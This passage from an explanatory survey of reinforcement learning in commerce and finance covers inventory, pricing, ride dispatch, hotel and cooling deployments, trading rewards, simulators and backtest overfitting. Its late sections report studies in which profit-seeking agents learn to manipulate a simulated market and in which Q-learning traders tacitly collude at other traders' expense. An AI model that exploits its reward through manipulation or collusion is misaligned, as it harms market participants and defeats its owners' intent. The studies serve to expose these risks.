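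These weights wouldn't suit a cake shop. If the shop raises its order from eight cakes to nine, it goes from running out on one day in three to never running out, while its turnover time rises only from a third of a day to half a day. Alibaba's weights give the order of nine a much better score, although the ninth cake never sells and costs the shop 6 a day. The stockout rate counts a day as a failure even if the last cake went to the last customer, and it counts a day with one disappointed customer the same as a day with a hundred. Ordering too much matters less for goods that keep, because a unit left over today can sell next week.

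Turnover time is also hard to split into daily rewards because it is a ratio over a whole period. Alibaba approximates it by attributing to each order the turnover time between its arrival and the next order's arrival.

The agent trained by replaying recorded product histories, as Amazon's did. In one round of tests, Alibaba used 50,000 products over 90 days. When a product sold out partway through a day, the company estimated the full day's demand from the time it ran out. If the cake shop sold the last of its six cakes three quarters of the way through the day, this method would estimate a demand of eight, assuming customers arrive at a steady rate.

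Xie and colleagues built a classical stocking rule, called base stock, into the policy. The neural network chooses a target for the total stock, and a fixed formula turns the target into an order:

$$\text{order} = \max(\text{target} - \text{stock on hand or on its way},\; 0)$$

Suppose the cake shop also sells candles. If the network sets a target of 60, and the shop has 25 candles and another 20 on their way, it orders 15. The network outputs five coefficients rather than the target itself, and the formula multiplies them by short-term and long-term past sales, short-term and long-term forecasts, and a constant. This lets one network serve products that sell ten units a week and products that sell ten thousand.

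These formulas guide the policy directly, rather than through the reward, by making sensible orders easy to find. The network could still learn to cancel them out. On 5,000 products from a later period, the same algorithm without the formulas had a stockout rate ten percentage points higher and a turnover time six days longer. Each version had only ten tuning runs of about a day each, so a longer search might have narrowed the gap.

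| Period | Products under the new policy | Compared with | Turnover time | Stockout rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10% of imported products | The other imported products, before and after | −9.53 days | −0.83 points |
| April 2025 | All imported products | Simulation of the old policy | −1 day | No clear change |
| April 2025 | 87% of domestic products | Simulation of the old policy | −2 days | No clear change |
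| July–August 2025 | Imported products | The same months of 2024 | −20% | Not noticeably worse |

The pilot in the first row has the most impressive result, but Xie and colleagues say that Alibaba picked those products because they had problems and plenty of room for improvement. Products chosen during a bad spell often recover on their own, so the new policy may not have caused all of the improvement. The April figures are a better guide to the benefit across the whole range, but they compare real results with simulated ones, so any error in the simulation appears as a gain or a loss. Alibaba had also used reinforcement learning on part of its range since 2020, and some of the old policies came from it. The April figures therefore don't measure what reinforcement learning would add at a company that had never used it.

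Alibaba estimates that the new policy reduced its stock by 350 million yuan, or 7%, assuming average stock worth 5 billion yuan. The company would still own that money in another form, so it saves only the cost of the capital, about 13.3 million yuan a year.

### Setting prices on Tmall

The earlier pricing project on the same marketplace had more trouble with its reward. Previous researchers had mostly used revenue as the reward. In *Dynamic Pricing on E-commerce Platform with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that the number of people visiting a product's page varied so much that it obscured the effect of the price, so they divided revenue by the number of visitors.

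Suppose the cake shop sells online. On Monday the price is 10 and eight of 100 visitors buy, so revenue is 80, or 0.80 per visitor. On Tuesday the price is 9 and five of 50 visitors buy. Revenue falls to 45, but revenue per visitor rises to 0.90, which suggests that the lower price was a good idea.

Revenue per visitor is still a proxy, and it is a reasonable reward only when the price has little effect on how many people visit. If the lower price had itself attracted 200 visitors and 16 of them had bought, revenue would have risen to 144 while revenue per visitor fell to 0.72. The agent would then learn to avoid a discount that had nearly doubled the shop's income.

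Revenue per visitor worked as a reward for luxury goods, where it tended to rise when prices fell (a correlation of −0.57 over 90 days). For everyday goods such as sweets, the correlation was only 0.15, and revenue per visitor fluctuated for other reasons. Liu and colleagues expected training on it to be unstable, so for these goods they rewarded the change in revenue per visitor since an earlier day.

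This looks like a different goal, but for a product that stays on sale indefinitely it is nearly the same one. If $c_t$ is revenue per visitor on day $t$ and the comparison is with the day before, the discounted return is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,(c_{t+1+k}-c_{t+k}) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k c_{t+1+k} \;-\; c_t$$

The sum on the right is the return from the old reward. The new return is that sum scaled down by a constant factor, minus today's figure, which the agent can no longer change. So the best policy stays the same, and any benefit must come from easier learning. In tests on held-out records, the policy trained on changes did better and varied less than the one trained on levels.

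Each agent first learned from past pricing decisions. For the offline tests, Liu and colleagues had about 2.4 million records covering 40,000 everyday products over 60 days. The agent could change a price once a day and had to stay between the lowest and highest prices in the product's recent history. This limit prevented absurd prices, but it also kept the agent from discovering that a product had always been priced too low.

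Liu and colleagues compared products priced by the agent with products of the same brand and category with similar past sales. They couldn't run an ordinary randomized test because showing customers different prices for the same product at the same time is illegal.

In the first experiment, the agent chose discounts for 500 luxury products during a 15-day sale, while managers priced 2,000 similar ones. The two groups of products had performed alike in the previous 15 days. Revenue and profit per visitor were rescaled separately. During the sale, revenue per visitor was 0.22 for the agent's products and 0.16 for the managers'. Profit per visitor was 0.16 for the agent and −0.04 for the managers, who had cut prices below cost. The agent also priced below cost on one day, but profits recovered strongly afterwards. However, profit per visitor isn't a fair measure of the managers' work if they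 were also trying to clear stock.

The second experiment covered 1,000 everyday products and 3,000 matched ones. Each group was scored on the change in its revenue per visitor from the same day a year earlier, scaled so that the managers' group scored 1. The agent scored 5.10 in the first month, which means that this change, not revenue itself, was about five times as large for its products as for the managers'. In the second month, an agent that could set any price within the range scored 6.07, and one that chose among 100 price bands scored 5.03.

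The managers had too many products to watch closely. They usually set prices at the start of the month and changed them only for products whose revenue disappointed them. Some of the agent's advantage may therefore come from reviewing every price every day, which a much simpler program could also do. Liu and colleagues didn't compare the agent with such a program.

### Matching drivers and passengers at DiDi

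In Rawat's account of DiDi's system, the agent estimates how much a driver at a given place can expect to earn during the rest of the day. That estimate is one part of the score for each pairing of driver and passenger. Every two seconds, ordinary matching software, not the agent, chooses the set of pairs with the highest total score.

For a trip that takes a driver from place $s$ to place $s'$, the score is roughly

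$$p\,\big[\,w_1\,\text{fare} + w_2\,\big(\gamma V(s') - V(s)\big) - w_3\,\text{penalty}\,\big]$$

Here $p$ is the probability that nobody cancels, $V$ is the learned value of a place, and the penalty covers things like a long drive to the pickup. DiDi first converts these three quantities to a common scale, and tuned the weights in a simulator.

Suppose a driver is in a district worth 35 for the rest of the day. One trip pays 12 and ends in a suburb worth 30, and another pays 10 and ends in the centre, which is worth 40. With equal weights, no discounting, no penalty and no cancellations, the first trip scores 12 − 5 = 7 and the second scores 10 + 5 = 15, so the software ranks the lower-fare trip higher. The middle term, the change in district value, has the same form as a potential-based shaping reward, with the learned value as the potential. It brings the rest of the day into a decision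 that otherwise covers only the current two seconds.

The reward used to learn these values is the driver's fare. The agent learns from live trips and updates a table of values by location every ten seconds. An earlier version used a neural network trained on past records, but the table took less computation to consult at this speed. The matching software still makes every assignment, so a wrong value can lead to a poor match but not an impossible one.

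DiDi tested the system for two weeks in five cities, switching between the new and old versions every three hours. Driver income rose by 1.34% on average, weighted by the number of calls, and the share of completed trips by 0.42%. The change in driver income ranged from +1.98% in one large city to −0.74% in one of the smaller ones.

Three hours is a short period for a policy meant to leave drivers in better places. When the old version takes over, it starts with drivers the new one has already positioned well, which could make the measured gain too small. A comparison with other cities after the full launch found a gain of 5.3% on DiDi's main measure, but the company doesn't disclose what that measure is, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

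### A hotel chain that learned from real guests

China Lodging Group, a budget hotel chain, had its agent learn from real bookings instead of a simulator. Rawat reports that the company didn't believe it could build a trustworthy simulator, because demand kept changing and its records didn't include the guests it had turned away. The company made learning from real bookings practical by keeping the problem very small.

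For each night, the agent tracked how far the 90-day booking period had advanced (in ten stages) and how much money each room had brought in so far (in eleven levels). It chose an average discount of 10%, 20% or 30%. The policy therefore depended on 330 numbers, which managers could read as a table. A conventional optimizer turned the average discount into a number of rooms for each of five customer groups, such as members and travel-agency guests. The reward was the money from bookings, minus cancellations.

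The company estimated the starting values from three months of past bookings. After that, each completed night updated the table with the money received. The agent explored 10% of the time by choosing a random discount within one step of its current best. A bad experiment might sell some rooms at 20% off instead of 10%, a loss the hotel could easily afford.

The pilot ran in five Shanghai hotels from March to June 2015. As on Tmall, the company couldn't charge guests different prices at the same time, so the researchers compared each hotel with a weighted mixture of 271 others, a method known as synthetic control. Revenue per available room rose by a statistically significant 11.8%, and the chain adopted the system. The increases in room rates and occupancy were not significant. With only five hotels, the size of the gain is uncertain, even if the improvement is real.

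This is an exception to the usual practice of doing most of the learning before going live. It worked here because each decision had only three options and none could do much damage. The same approach would be dangerous for a pricing agent with a hundred price bands and thousands of products.

### Cooling commercial buildings

The cooling project controlled a more complicated machine, with stricter limits on what could go wrong. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) describes live experiments that DeepMind and Google ran with Trane Technologies, a building management systems provider, at two sites. The agent reduced energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other.

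The two sites Rawat describes were a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The reward was the negative of the energy that the cooling plant used in each five-minute step. Comfort and safety were limits, so the agent couldn't save energy by letting the clinic get too hot. The agent chose target temperatures and similar settings, and switched some equipment on or off, while the plant's existing controllers did the rest.

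The agent first learned from the plant's operating records and then retrained every day on everything collected so far. It used several models to predict the energy use and the future sensor readings that would follow from each possible action. It considered an action safe only if

$$\mu(s,a) + \alpha\,\sigma(s,a) \le u$$

where $\mu$ (mu) is the average prediction for a reading, $\sigma$ (sigma) is the disagreement among the models, and $u$ is the limit. Suppose a water temperature must stay below 8 degrees, the models predict 7.5 on average, and their disagreement is 0.4. With $\alpha = 1$ the cautious prediction is 7.9, so the agent may take the action. With $\alpha = 2$ it is 8.3, and the agent has to choose something else. This is pessimism again, but it applies to the limits and not to the reward.

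The tests lasted about three months at each site, with control alternating daily between the agent and the old system. The agent kept within the comfort limits about as often as the old system did. Engineers had already tuned the old system, which made it harder to beat. Savings over a whole year could be smaller, because the tests took place in mild seasons and the savings were larger in cool weather, when the plant had spare capacity.

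### Small roles and uneven evidence

| Case | What the agent chose | What stayed in place | Source of experience | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's stock | A target stock level | The stocking formula | Replayed product histories | Turnover time 1 to 2 days shorter |
| Tmall's prices | A price each day | The range of past prices | Past prices, then live sales | More profit per visitor than managers |
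| DiDi's dispatch | The value of each place | The matching software | Live trips | Driver income up 1.3% |
| Hotels | An average discount | The room optimizer | Past bookings, then live ones | Revenue per room up 11.8% |
| Cooling | Plant settings | Existing controllers and a fallback | Plant records, retrained daily | Energy use down 9% and 13% |

The Tmall agent had the most freedom because the prices it chose went directly to customers, limited only by the price range. In the other cases, a conventional program handled much of the task, which limits the damage from a bad policy and reduces how much the agent has to learn. A few months of bookings were enough to train the hotel agent only because it had so little to decide.

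Rawat concludes that reported gains over established systems are typically one or two percent. That fits the result at DiDi, where the old software was already good and the test was large. It doesn't fit the results from the hotels or the cooling plants, but those cover only five hotels and two sites. The percentages also measure different things, so raising every driver's income by 1% in a large city may be worth far more than saving 13% of one building's cooling bill.

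Most of these figures come from people who built or ran the systems, and the companies keep some of the details secret. Companies also have little reason to publish failed projects, so the five cases show that reinforcement learning can work in a business but not how often attempts succeed.

### Does conservative Q-learning reach production?

None of the five cases uses conservative or implicit Q-learning, two of the best-known methods for learning from fixed records. Rawat states that no confirmed production system runs either as an unconstrained standalone controller.

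The survey's example of conservative Q-learning in production is an advertising system at Meta. Meta used conservative Q-learning to tune a couple of dozen adjustable numbers in its existing rule for bidding on advertising space, then discarded the neural network that had estimated the action values. In two tests, each a week long, the new numbers improved Meta's main measure by 0.17% and 0.16%. To collect varied records, Meta had first added random noise to its bids on part of its traffic for two weeks, which reduced performance there by about half a percent. About six weeks of the later gain would have made up for the loss even if Meta had added noise on all its traffic.

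LinkedIn's notification system fits Rawat's claim less well. *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) describes a policy, trained with conservative Q-learning, that decides whether to send each notification. Its reward adds up site visits and predicted clicks, and subtracts a penalty for every notification sent. The policy learned from one week of records from a small share of users, for whom the old system had made some choices at random.

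LinkedIn tested two versions on live users, one with the conservative penalty and one without. It compared both with a well-tuned system that predicted visits and clicks and sent a notification when the combined score was high enough.

| Change from the old system | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to the site | No significant change | +0.24% |
| Weekly active users | −0.69% | +0.18% |
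| Notifications sent | +7.72% | −1.73% |
| Share of notifications clicked | −7.79% | +2.26% |

The version without the penalty sent more notifications and lost active users, which made it worse than the old system. The version with the penalty did better on every measure, and LinkedIn extended it to all users. This is unusually direct evidence that pessimism helps outside benchmarks, though from only one company and one kind of decision.

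Whether LinkedIn's system contradicts Rawat depends on what "unconstrained" means. The policy chooses between only two options for notifications that other software proposes, but its decision is final, whereas Facebook's notification system had a separate controller adjusting the threshold. If having few possible actions makes a system constrained, then hardly any system in Rawat's survey is unconstrained, and the claim is little evidence about conservative Q-learning in particular. If the claim means that no company lets such a policy make live decisions by itself, Prabhakar and colleagues describe a counterexample that was already serving hundreds of millions of people four years before the survey appeared.

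## Trading: rewards, market replay and market simulators

Profit is an incomplete reward for a trading agent because it leaves out risk and the law. Exchanges keep detailed records of past prices that the agent can train on, but those prices don't show how the market would have reacted to the agent's own orders.

### Market makers that speculate

A market maker offers all day to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference, or spread. Suppose a share's mid-price, halfway between the best offers to buy and to sell, is 100. A market maker that offers to buy at 99 and sell at 101 earns 20 if it buys ten shares and sells ten. If it only buys, it holds an inventory of ten shares, whose value changes with the price.

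The obvious reward is profit. In *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning*, Spooner, Savani and colleagues (2018) split it into two parts:

$$\Psi = \text{gain from trading at prices better than the mid-price} \;+\; \text{inventory} \times \Delta m$$

where $\Delta m$ is the change in the mid-price. Buying ten shares at 99 earns 10 straight away. If the price then moves by 2, the inventory gains or loses 20, twice what the trade earned. Agents trained on plain profit learned to hold large inventories and bet on the direction of the price.

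Spooner and colleagues tried two ways of dampening the inventory term. The symmetric version removes a fraction $\eta$ (eta) of both gains and losses. The asymmetric version removes it only from gains:

$$r = \Psi - \max(0,\; \eta \times \text{inventory} \times \Delta m)$$

With $\eta = 0.6$, an inventory gain of 20 counts as 8, but a loss of 20 still counts as 20. If the two are equally likely, holding the shares has an expected reward of −6, so the agent should avoid it. Holding becomes worthwhile only when the chance of a gain is above 71%. Under symmetric dampening, the gain and the loss both count as 8, so the expected reward of holding at even odds is still zero and the agent has no reason to avoid it.

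The table gives average daily profits on later test days, plus or minus one standard deviation, in tens of thousands of market spreads.

| Share | Plain profit | Symmetric dampening | Asymmetric dampening |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC | −12.45 ± 155.31 | −11.80 ± 214.15 | 13.88 ± 10.60 |
| Vodafone | 6.65 ± 37.26 | 8.87 ± 93.14 | 9.63 ± 6.94 |
| Santander | 39.59 ± 255.68 | 27.38 ± 155.93 | 5.79 ± 13.24 |
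| Generali | 9.05 ± 37.81 | 9.07 ± 68.39 | −0.10 ± 1.04 |

Asymmetric dampening made daily profits steadier on all ten shares in the study, but average profit rose on five and fell on the other five. Unlike a potential-based hint, the dampening changes which policy is best. That is reasonable if the owner wants a market maker that earns its profit from the spread, but it will discourage some profitable speculation.

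The same behaviour appears in other simulations. In *Reinforcement Learning for Market Making in a Multi-agent Dealer Market* (2019), Ganesh, Vadori and colleagues found that their agent held shares when prices drifted up and owed shares (a negative inventory) when prices drifted down. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that rewards which ignore inventory can produce ineffective and unstable agents.

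Another remedy is a penalty on the square of the inventory, which *Market Making with Deep Reinforcement Learning from Limit Order Books* (2023) combines with a dampened profit. The penalty for holding 20 shares is then four times the penalty for holding ten. If the penalty is too large, the agent can avoid it by quoting prices so poor that nobody trades. Spooner and colleagues' reward is still used, for instance as a baseline in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026).

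### Rewarding a portfolio

A portfolio agent decides how much money to put into each asset, and its usual reward is the change in the portfolio's value, minus trading fees. An agent that maximizes the expected reward will turn down a certain gain of 4% for a coin toss that either doubles its money or loses 90% of it, because the toss gains 5% on average. But one win and one loss would leave the agent with a fifth of its starting money.

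Designers can subtract a penalty for variation in returns from the reward, but then they have to choose its weight. The penalty also depends on what happened during training, so a strategy that earns a little every day and loses everything in a crash looks almost free of risk if the records contain no crash.

Investors often judge a portfolio by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. This describes a whole period, so it can't directly serve as a daily reward. In *Learning to Trade via Direct Reinforcement* (2001), John Moody and Matthew Saffell used the differential Sharpe ratio, which estimates how much the latest return changes a running Sharpe ratio:

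$$D_t = \frac{B_{t-1}(R_t - A_{t-1}) - \tfrac{1}{2}A_{t-1}(R_t^2 - B_{t-1})}{(B_{t-1} - A_{t-1}^2)^{3/2}}$$

Here $R_t$ is the latest return, and $A$ and $B$ are running averages of past returns and of their squares. Suppose returns are in per cent, $A$ is 1 and $B$ is 5. A 5% gain in a day then gives a reward of 1.25, the highest possible. A 10% gain gives −0.31, the same as no gain. The reward is this low because such a large gain also makes returns more variable, so the agent is discouraged from very good days as well as bad ones. The reward also depends on past returns, so the state has to include $A$ and $B$.

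### Selling a large order

In the third task, execution, someone has already decided to sell, say, 1,000 shares, and the agent only chooses how quickly. A common reward is the negative of the shortfall, which is the order's value at the starting price minus the money the sale brings in. If the starting price is 100 and the sale brings in 99,600, the shortfall is 400.

The starting price is a useful benchmark because the agent can't influence it. But the shortfall also includes price movements unrelated to the agent's skill. If prices rose during most of the training period, the agent will learn to wait, which is a bet that prices will keep rising. The designer must also penalize shares left unsold at the deadline, or the agent can keep its shortfall low by selling only when the price is above the starting price.

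A large sale also pushes the price down, because it uses up the best offers to buy. This effect is called market impact. Suppose each order costs 0.001 times the square of its size, and the price recovers between orders. Selling all 1,000 shares at once costs 1,000, while ten orders of 100 cost 10 each, or 100 in total.

Selling slowly leaves the owner exposed to price changes for longer, so designers often add a penalty for risk. For example, the penalty after each order might be 0.0001 times the square of the number of unsold shares.

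| Equal orders | Impact cost | Risk penalty | Total in a real market | Total in replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 5 | 200 | 120 | 320 | 120 |
| 10 | 100 | 285 | 385 | 285 |

Splitting the sale into five orders is the best of these three choices. But the recorded prices in replay stay the same whatever the agent does, so none of the choices has an impact cost there. If the reward penalizes risk at all, an agent trained in replay will sell everything at once, which is the most expensive choice in the real market. Without that penalty, the agent has no reason to prefer one schedule to another.

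A designer can add an estimate of market-impact costs to the replay, but the agent's trading schedule will then depend on that estimate. Replay is less misleading when orders are small. Spooner and colleagues trained their market maker in replay and argued that its orders were too small to affect the market much.

Even then, Spooner and colleagues had to guess when the agent's orders would have been filled. Orders at the same price wait in a queue, and the records didn't show whether a cancelled order had been ahead of the agent's. The researchers assumed that cancellations were spread evenly through the queue, so with 300 shares ahead of the agent's order and 100 behind, a cancelled order would have a 75% chance of being ahead.

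### Simulated markets that react

An interactive simulator replaces the fixed prices with simulated traders. The best-known open one is ABIDES (Byrd, Hybinette and Balch, 2019). It can run tens of thousands of traders, who send orders to a simulated exchange in messages modelled on NASDAQ's. Each message can arrive after a realistic delay. If the learning agent sells a large number of shares, it uses up the waiting buy orders, the price falls, and the other traders can respond.

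ABIDES can also replay historical data. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (2019) used this to compare replay with interactive simulation, with the same data and trading agents. MAXE, a later simulator built for speed, can run many simulations with slightly different settings in parallel (*Fast Agent-Based Simulation Framework with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, 2020).

The simulated traders may be very crude. In one example from *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in a Realistic Limit Order Book Market Simulation* (2020), an agent trades against 100 "zero-intelligence" traders, a standard type that places orders without learning. A market of such traders can react to the agent's orders, but the reaction may be larger or smaller than a real market's.

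Researchers usually test a simulator's realism by checking whether its prices have the statistical properties of real ones. Extreme price changes should be more common than a bell curve predicts (fat tails), and large changes should tend to follow one another (volatility clustering). *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020) reports both for a simulated market. Its kurtosis, a measure of fat tails, was 11.5, and the correlation between successive squared returns was 0.08.

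Real markets range from about 1 to 100 on the first measure and from about 0 to 0.2 on the second, so very different simulators could pass. The test also covers only ordinary trading, so a simulator could match both statistics and still get the effect of a 1,000-share sale badly wrong. For an execution agent, a more useful test would compare the simulated effect of large orders with the measured effect of real ones.

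### Overfitting to past prices

Traders call a test on past prices a backtest. If a developer tries many versions of a strategy on the same prices, the best result will be partly due to luck. *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) describes a rule by Bailey and colleagues for how much data a developer needs to guard against this. Over one year, the measured Sharpe ratio of a strategy with no skill has a standard error of about 1. The best of 50 such strategies will have a measured ratio of about 2.25 on average, which most investors would find excellent. With five years of data, the best of 50 would still average about 1.

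Gort, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading*, measured overfitting in learning agents. For each method, they trained agents with 50 settings on prices from February to April 2022. They then divided the validation results into blocks of time, picked the best setting on some blocks, and checked how it ranked on the rest. The probability of overfitting is the share of all such splits in which the chosen setting ranks below the median on the remaining blocks. They rejected agents whose probability of overfitting was 10% or more.

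The agents were tested on ten cryptocurrencies in May and June 2022, when the market crashed twice. PPO, TD3 and SAC are standard learning algorithms.

| Agent or benchmark | Probability of overfitting | Return in the test |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary cross-validation | 7.9% | −55.5% |
| PPO, Gort and colleagues' method | 8.0% | −35.0% |
| TD3, same method | 9.6% | −59.1% |
| PPO, single validation period | 17.5% | −49.4% |
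| SAC, same method as TD3 | 21.3% | −59.5% |
| Equal amounts of each currency | – | −47.8% |
| Market index | – | −50.8% |

Gort and colleagues conclude that less overfitted agents earned higher returns, but the table supports this only weakly. The agent with the lowest probability of overfitting had a larger loss than an agent that failed the test, and TD3 passed but did much worse than the index. Only one of the five agents beat both benchmarks.

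The comparison also favoured the agents, which sold everything whenever an index of market volatility rose above about 90. Gort and colleagues set that threshold using the two crashes in the test period, which a real trader in April couldn't have known about. They also assumed that trades had no effect on prices.

The probability of overfitting measures only whether a winning strategy keeps its rank, not whether it makes money. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) reports a strategy found by a language model's search. Its Sharpe ratio fell from 1.69 on the design data to 0.18 on later data, but its probability of overfitting was only 1% because most of the other candidates lost money and it still ranked above them.

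Results can also depend on the random seed used in training. *AI Trading's Alpha Singularity* (2026) reports that a PPO-based system trained with three seeds had an average Sharpe ratio of −0.76, with a standard deviation of 2.20. With the first seed alone, it had looked like one of the strongest systems in the comparison. Developers should therefore train with several seeds.

### Learning to manipulate prices

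Manipulating prices is illegal in many countries, but it can raise profits, so a reward based only on profit can encourage it. Mizuta tested whether an agent could discover manipulation without anyone suggesting it. The experiment used a genetic algorithm, not reinforcement learning. The algorithm keeps the most profitable trading plans, combines and randomly alters them, and repeats the process.

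Each plan was a list of 800 actions (buy one share, sell one share, or do nothing) in a market with 900 simulated investors. The algorithm ran 10,000 plans for 1,500 generations, or 15 million simulations. The best plan began with heavy buying, which pushed the price up. Investors who followed trends then kept it rising, and the agent sold its shares at the higher price. When Mizuta ran the search on fixed prices instead, the agent couldn't learn to manipulate the price because its orders didn't move it, so it bought shares that were cheap compared with their underlying value.

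A simulator that reacts to an agent's trades can teach it to spread out a large sale, but also to manipulate the market. Mizuta's simulated market made manipulation unusually easy. Its investors put much more weight on recent price trends than on the share's underlying value, and they behaved identically in every simulation, so the algorithm could fit its plan to one exact sequence of events. Mizuta also ran the full search only once. The experiment shows that an agent seeking profit can learn to manipulate a market, but not how likely this is in a real one.

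Mizuta suggests requiring builders to prevent manipulation, because a builder who never intended it may escape responsibility under current US rules. A designer could cap the agent's share of trading or penalize known patterns of manipulation. As with other exploits, the penalty works only for patterns someone has thought of.

### Collusion without an agreement

Traders can also earn more by competing less. Suppose two traders know that an asset is worth 12 more than its current price, and each unit they order raises the price by 1. If each orders four units, the price rises by 8 and each earns 4 × 4 = 16. If each orders three, the price rises by 6 and each earns 3 × 6 = 18. But either could switch to four and earn 20, leaving the other with 15. Without some way to discourage switching, both would go back to ordering four.

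In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) put two identical Q-learning agents in a simulated market of this kind. In each period, both agents saw the value of a new asset and chose an order, while other traders added random orders. The state contained the previous price, the previous asset's value and the new asset's value. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times, and each run continued until the agents' policies had stayed the same for a million periods.

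With little random trading, the agents earned about 10% more than they would have by competing, and this extra profit was about three-quarters of what was possible under perfect cooperation. To find out how the agents sustained this profit, Dou and colleagues shifted the price unexpectedly. The agents ignored a very small shift, but after a larger one both traded aggressively for about two periods and then returned to smaller orders. When the researchers removed the previous price from the state, the agents could no longer react to such a shift, and the extra profit disappeared.

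When there was a lot of random trading, the agents also earned extra profit, but they did so without any such punishment, because they gave up on large orders too early. Suppose a large order earns either 30 or −10, with equal chance, and a small one always earns 8. The large order earns more on average, but an agent that loses 10 on its first try may not try it again, and so never corrects its low estimate. An agent that wins 30 keeps placing large orders until bad luck lowers its estimate. When both agents make this mistake, they trade cautiously and earn more at other traders' expense. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

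In a Bloomberg Law opinion piece, *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) argues that "collusion" is the wrong word because it means a secret agreement, and there was no agreement. That objection is fair, but the choice of word doesn't change how much money other traders lose.

It is harder to say whether the result would hold in real markets. The agents were identical, and learning took between 20 million and about 50 billion periods. At one period per second during trading hours, the low end would take more than three years and the high end about 8,500. Agents could do most of this learning in a simulator, but the simulator would have to contain rivals like the ones they later meet.

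Newer algorithms may learn to collude faster. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) found that two simulated firms setting prices could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods. In 36% of the simulations, the firms' learned punishments made it unprofitable to undercut for a single period. Frick studied shops' prices, not securities trading, but the result weakens the objection that collusion takes too long to learn. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) cites similar evidence from a study by Cont and Xiong, in which competing market makers learned to keep their spreads above the competitive level.

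Assuming identical agents is also somewhat realistic. Dou and colleagues point out that trading firms often build on similar underlying models, and *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that agents trained on similar data may share their errors.

Regulators have mostly responded with warnings and studies. According to Dou and colleagues, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has warned about collusion between AI systems and proposed rules on AI in 2023, while its European counterpart, ESMA, has reported on how securities markets use AI. Competition law generally requires evidence of communication or shared intent, so Dou and colleagues think current law largely fails to address this kind of collusion. The experiments suggest some fixes, such as removing the last price from the state or, in noisy markets, lowering the learning rate. But a trading firm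 has little reason to make either change, because both would reduce its profits.

### What is known about live trading

Dou and colleagues write that the SEC has approved a NASDAQ order type based on reinforcement learning, and that large trading platforms have begun to offer bots that also use the technique. This is evidence that the technique is used in trading, but not that it is profitable. Secrecy and unpublished failures are a problem here too, so outsiders can verify very little.

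The most detailed recent record, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), covers language models that traded according to users' instructions and settings, rather than agents trained on a trading reward. In the first group, 3,505 accounts traded cryptocurrencies with real money for 21 days in February and March 2026, and 16.2% ended with a profit. Fees of 2.3% per trade would have made it hard for anyone to profit.

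The second group traded mostly with pretend money at live prices from June 2026. Over one week in August, 15% of its active accounts made a profit, compared with 53% in a sample of ordinary traders on the same exchange. In the pretend accounts, orders never moved the price, just as in replay, so real trading would probably have gone worse. Barton and colleagues work for the laboratory that built both systems, so the poor results are more believable than good ones would have been.

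The agents in the second group also handled risk badly. They typically took positions worth five times the money they put up, whether the market was calm or volatile. The exchange forcibly closed 0.7% of positions to limit losses in the calmest markets and 4.3% in the most volatile. Agents that first worked out how far the price could move before the exchange would close their position took positions just as large. Barton and colleagues conclude that the limit on position size has to be in the software that places the orders.
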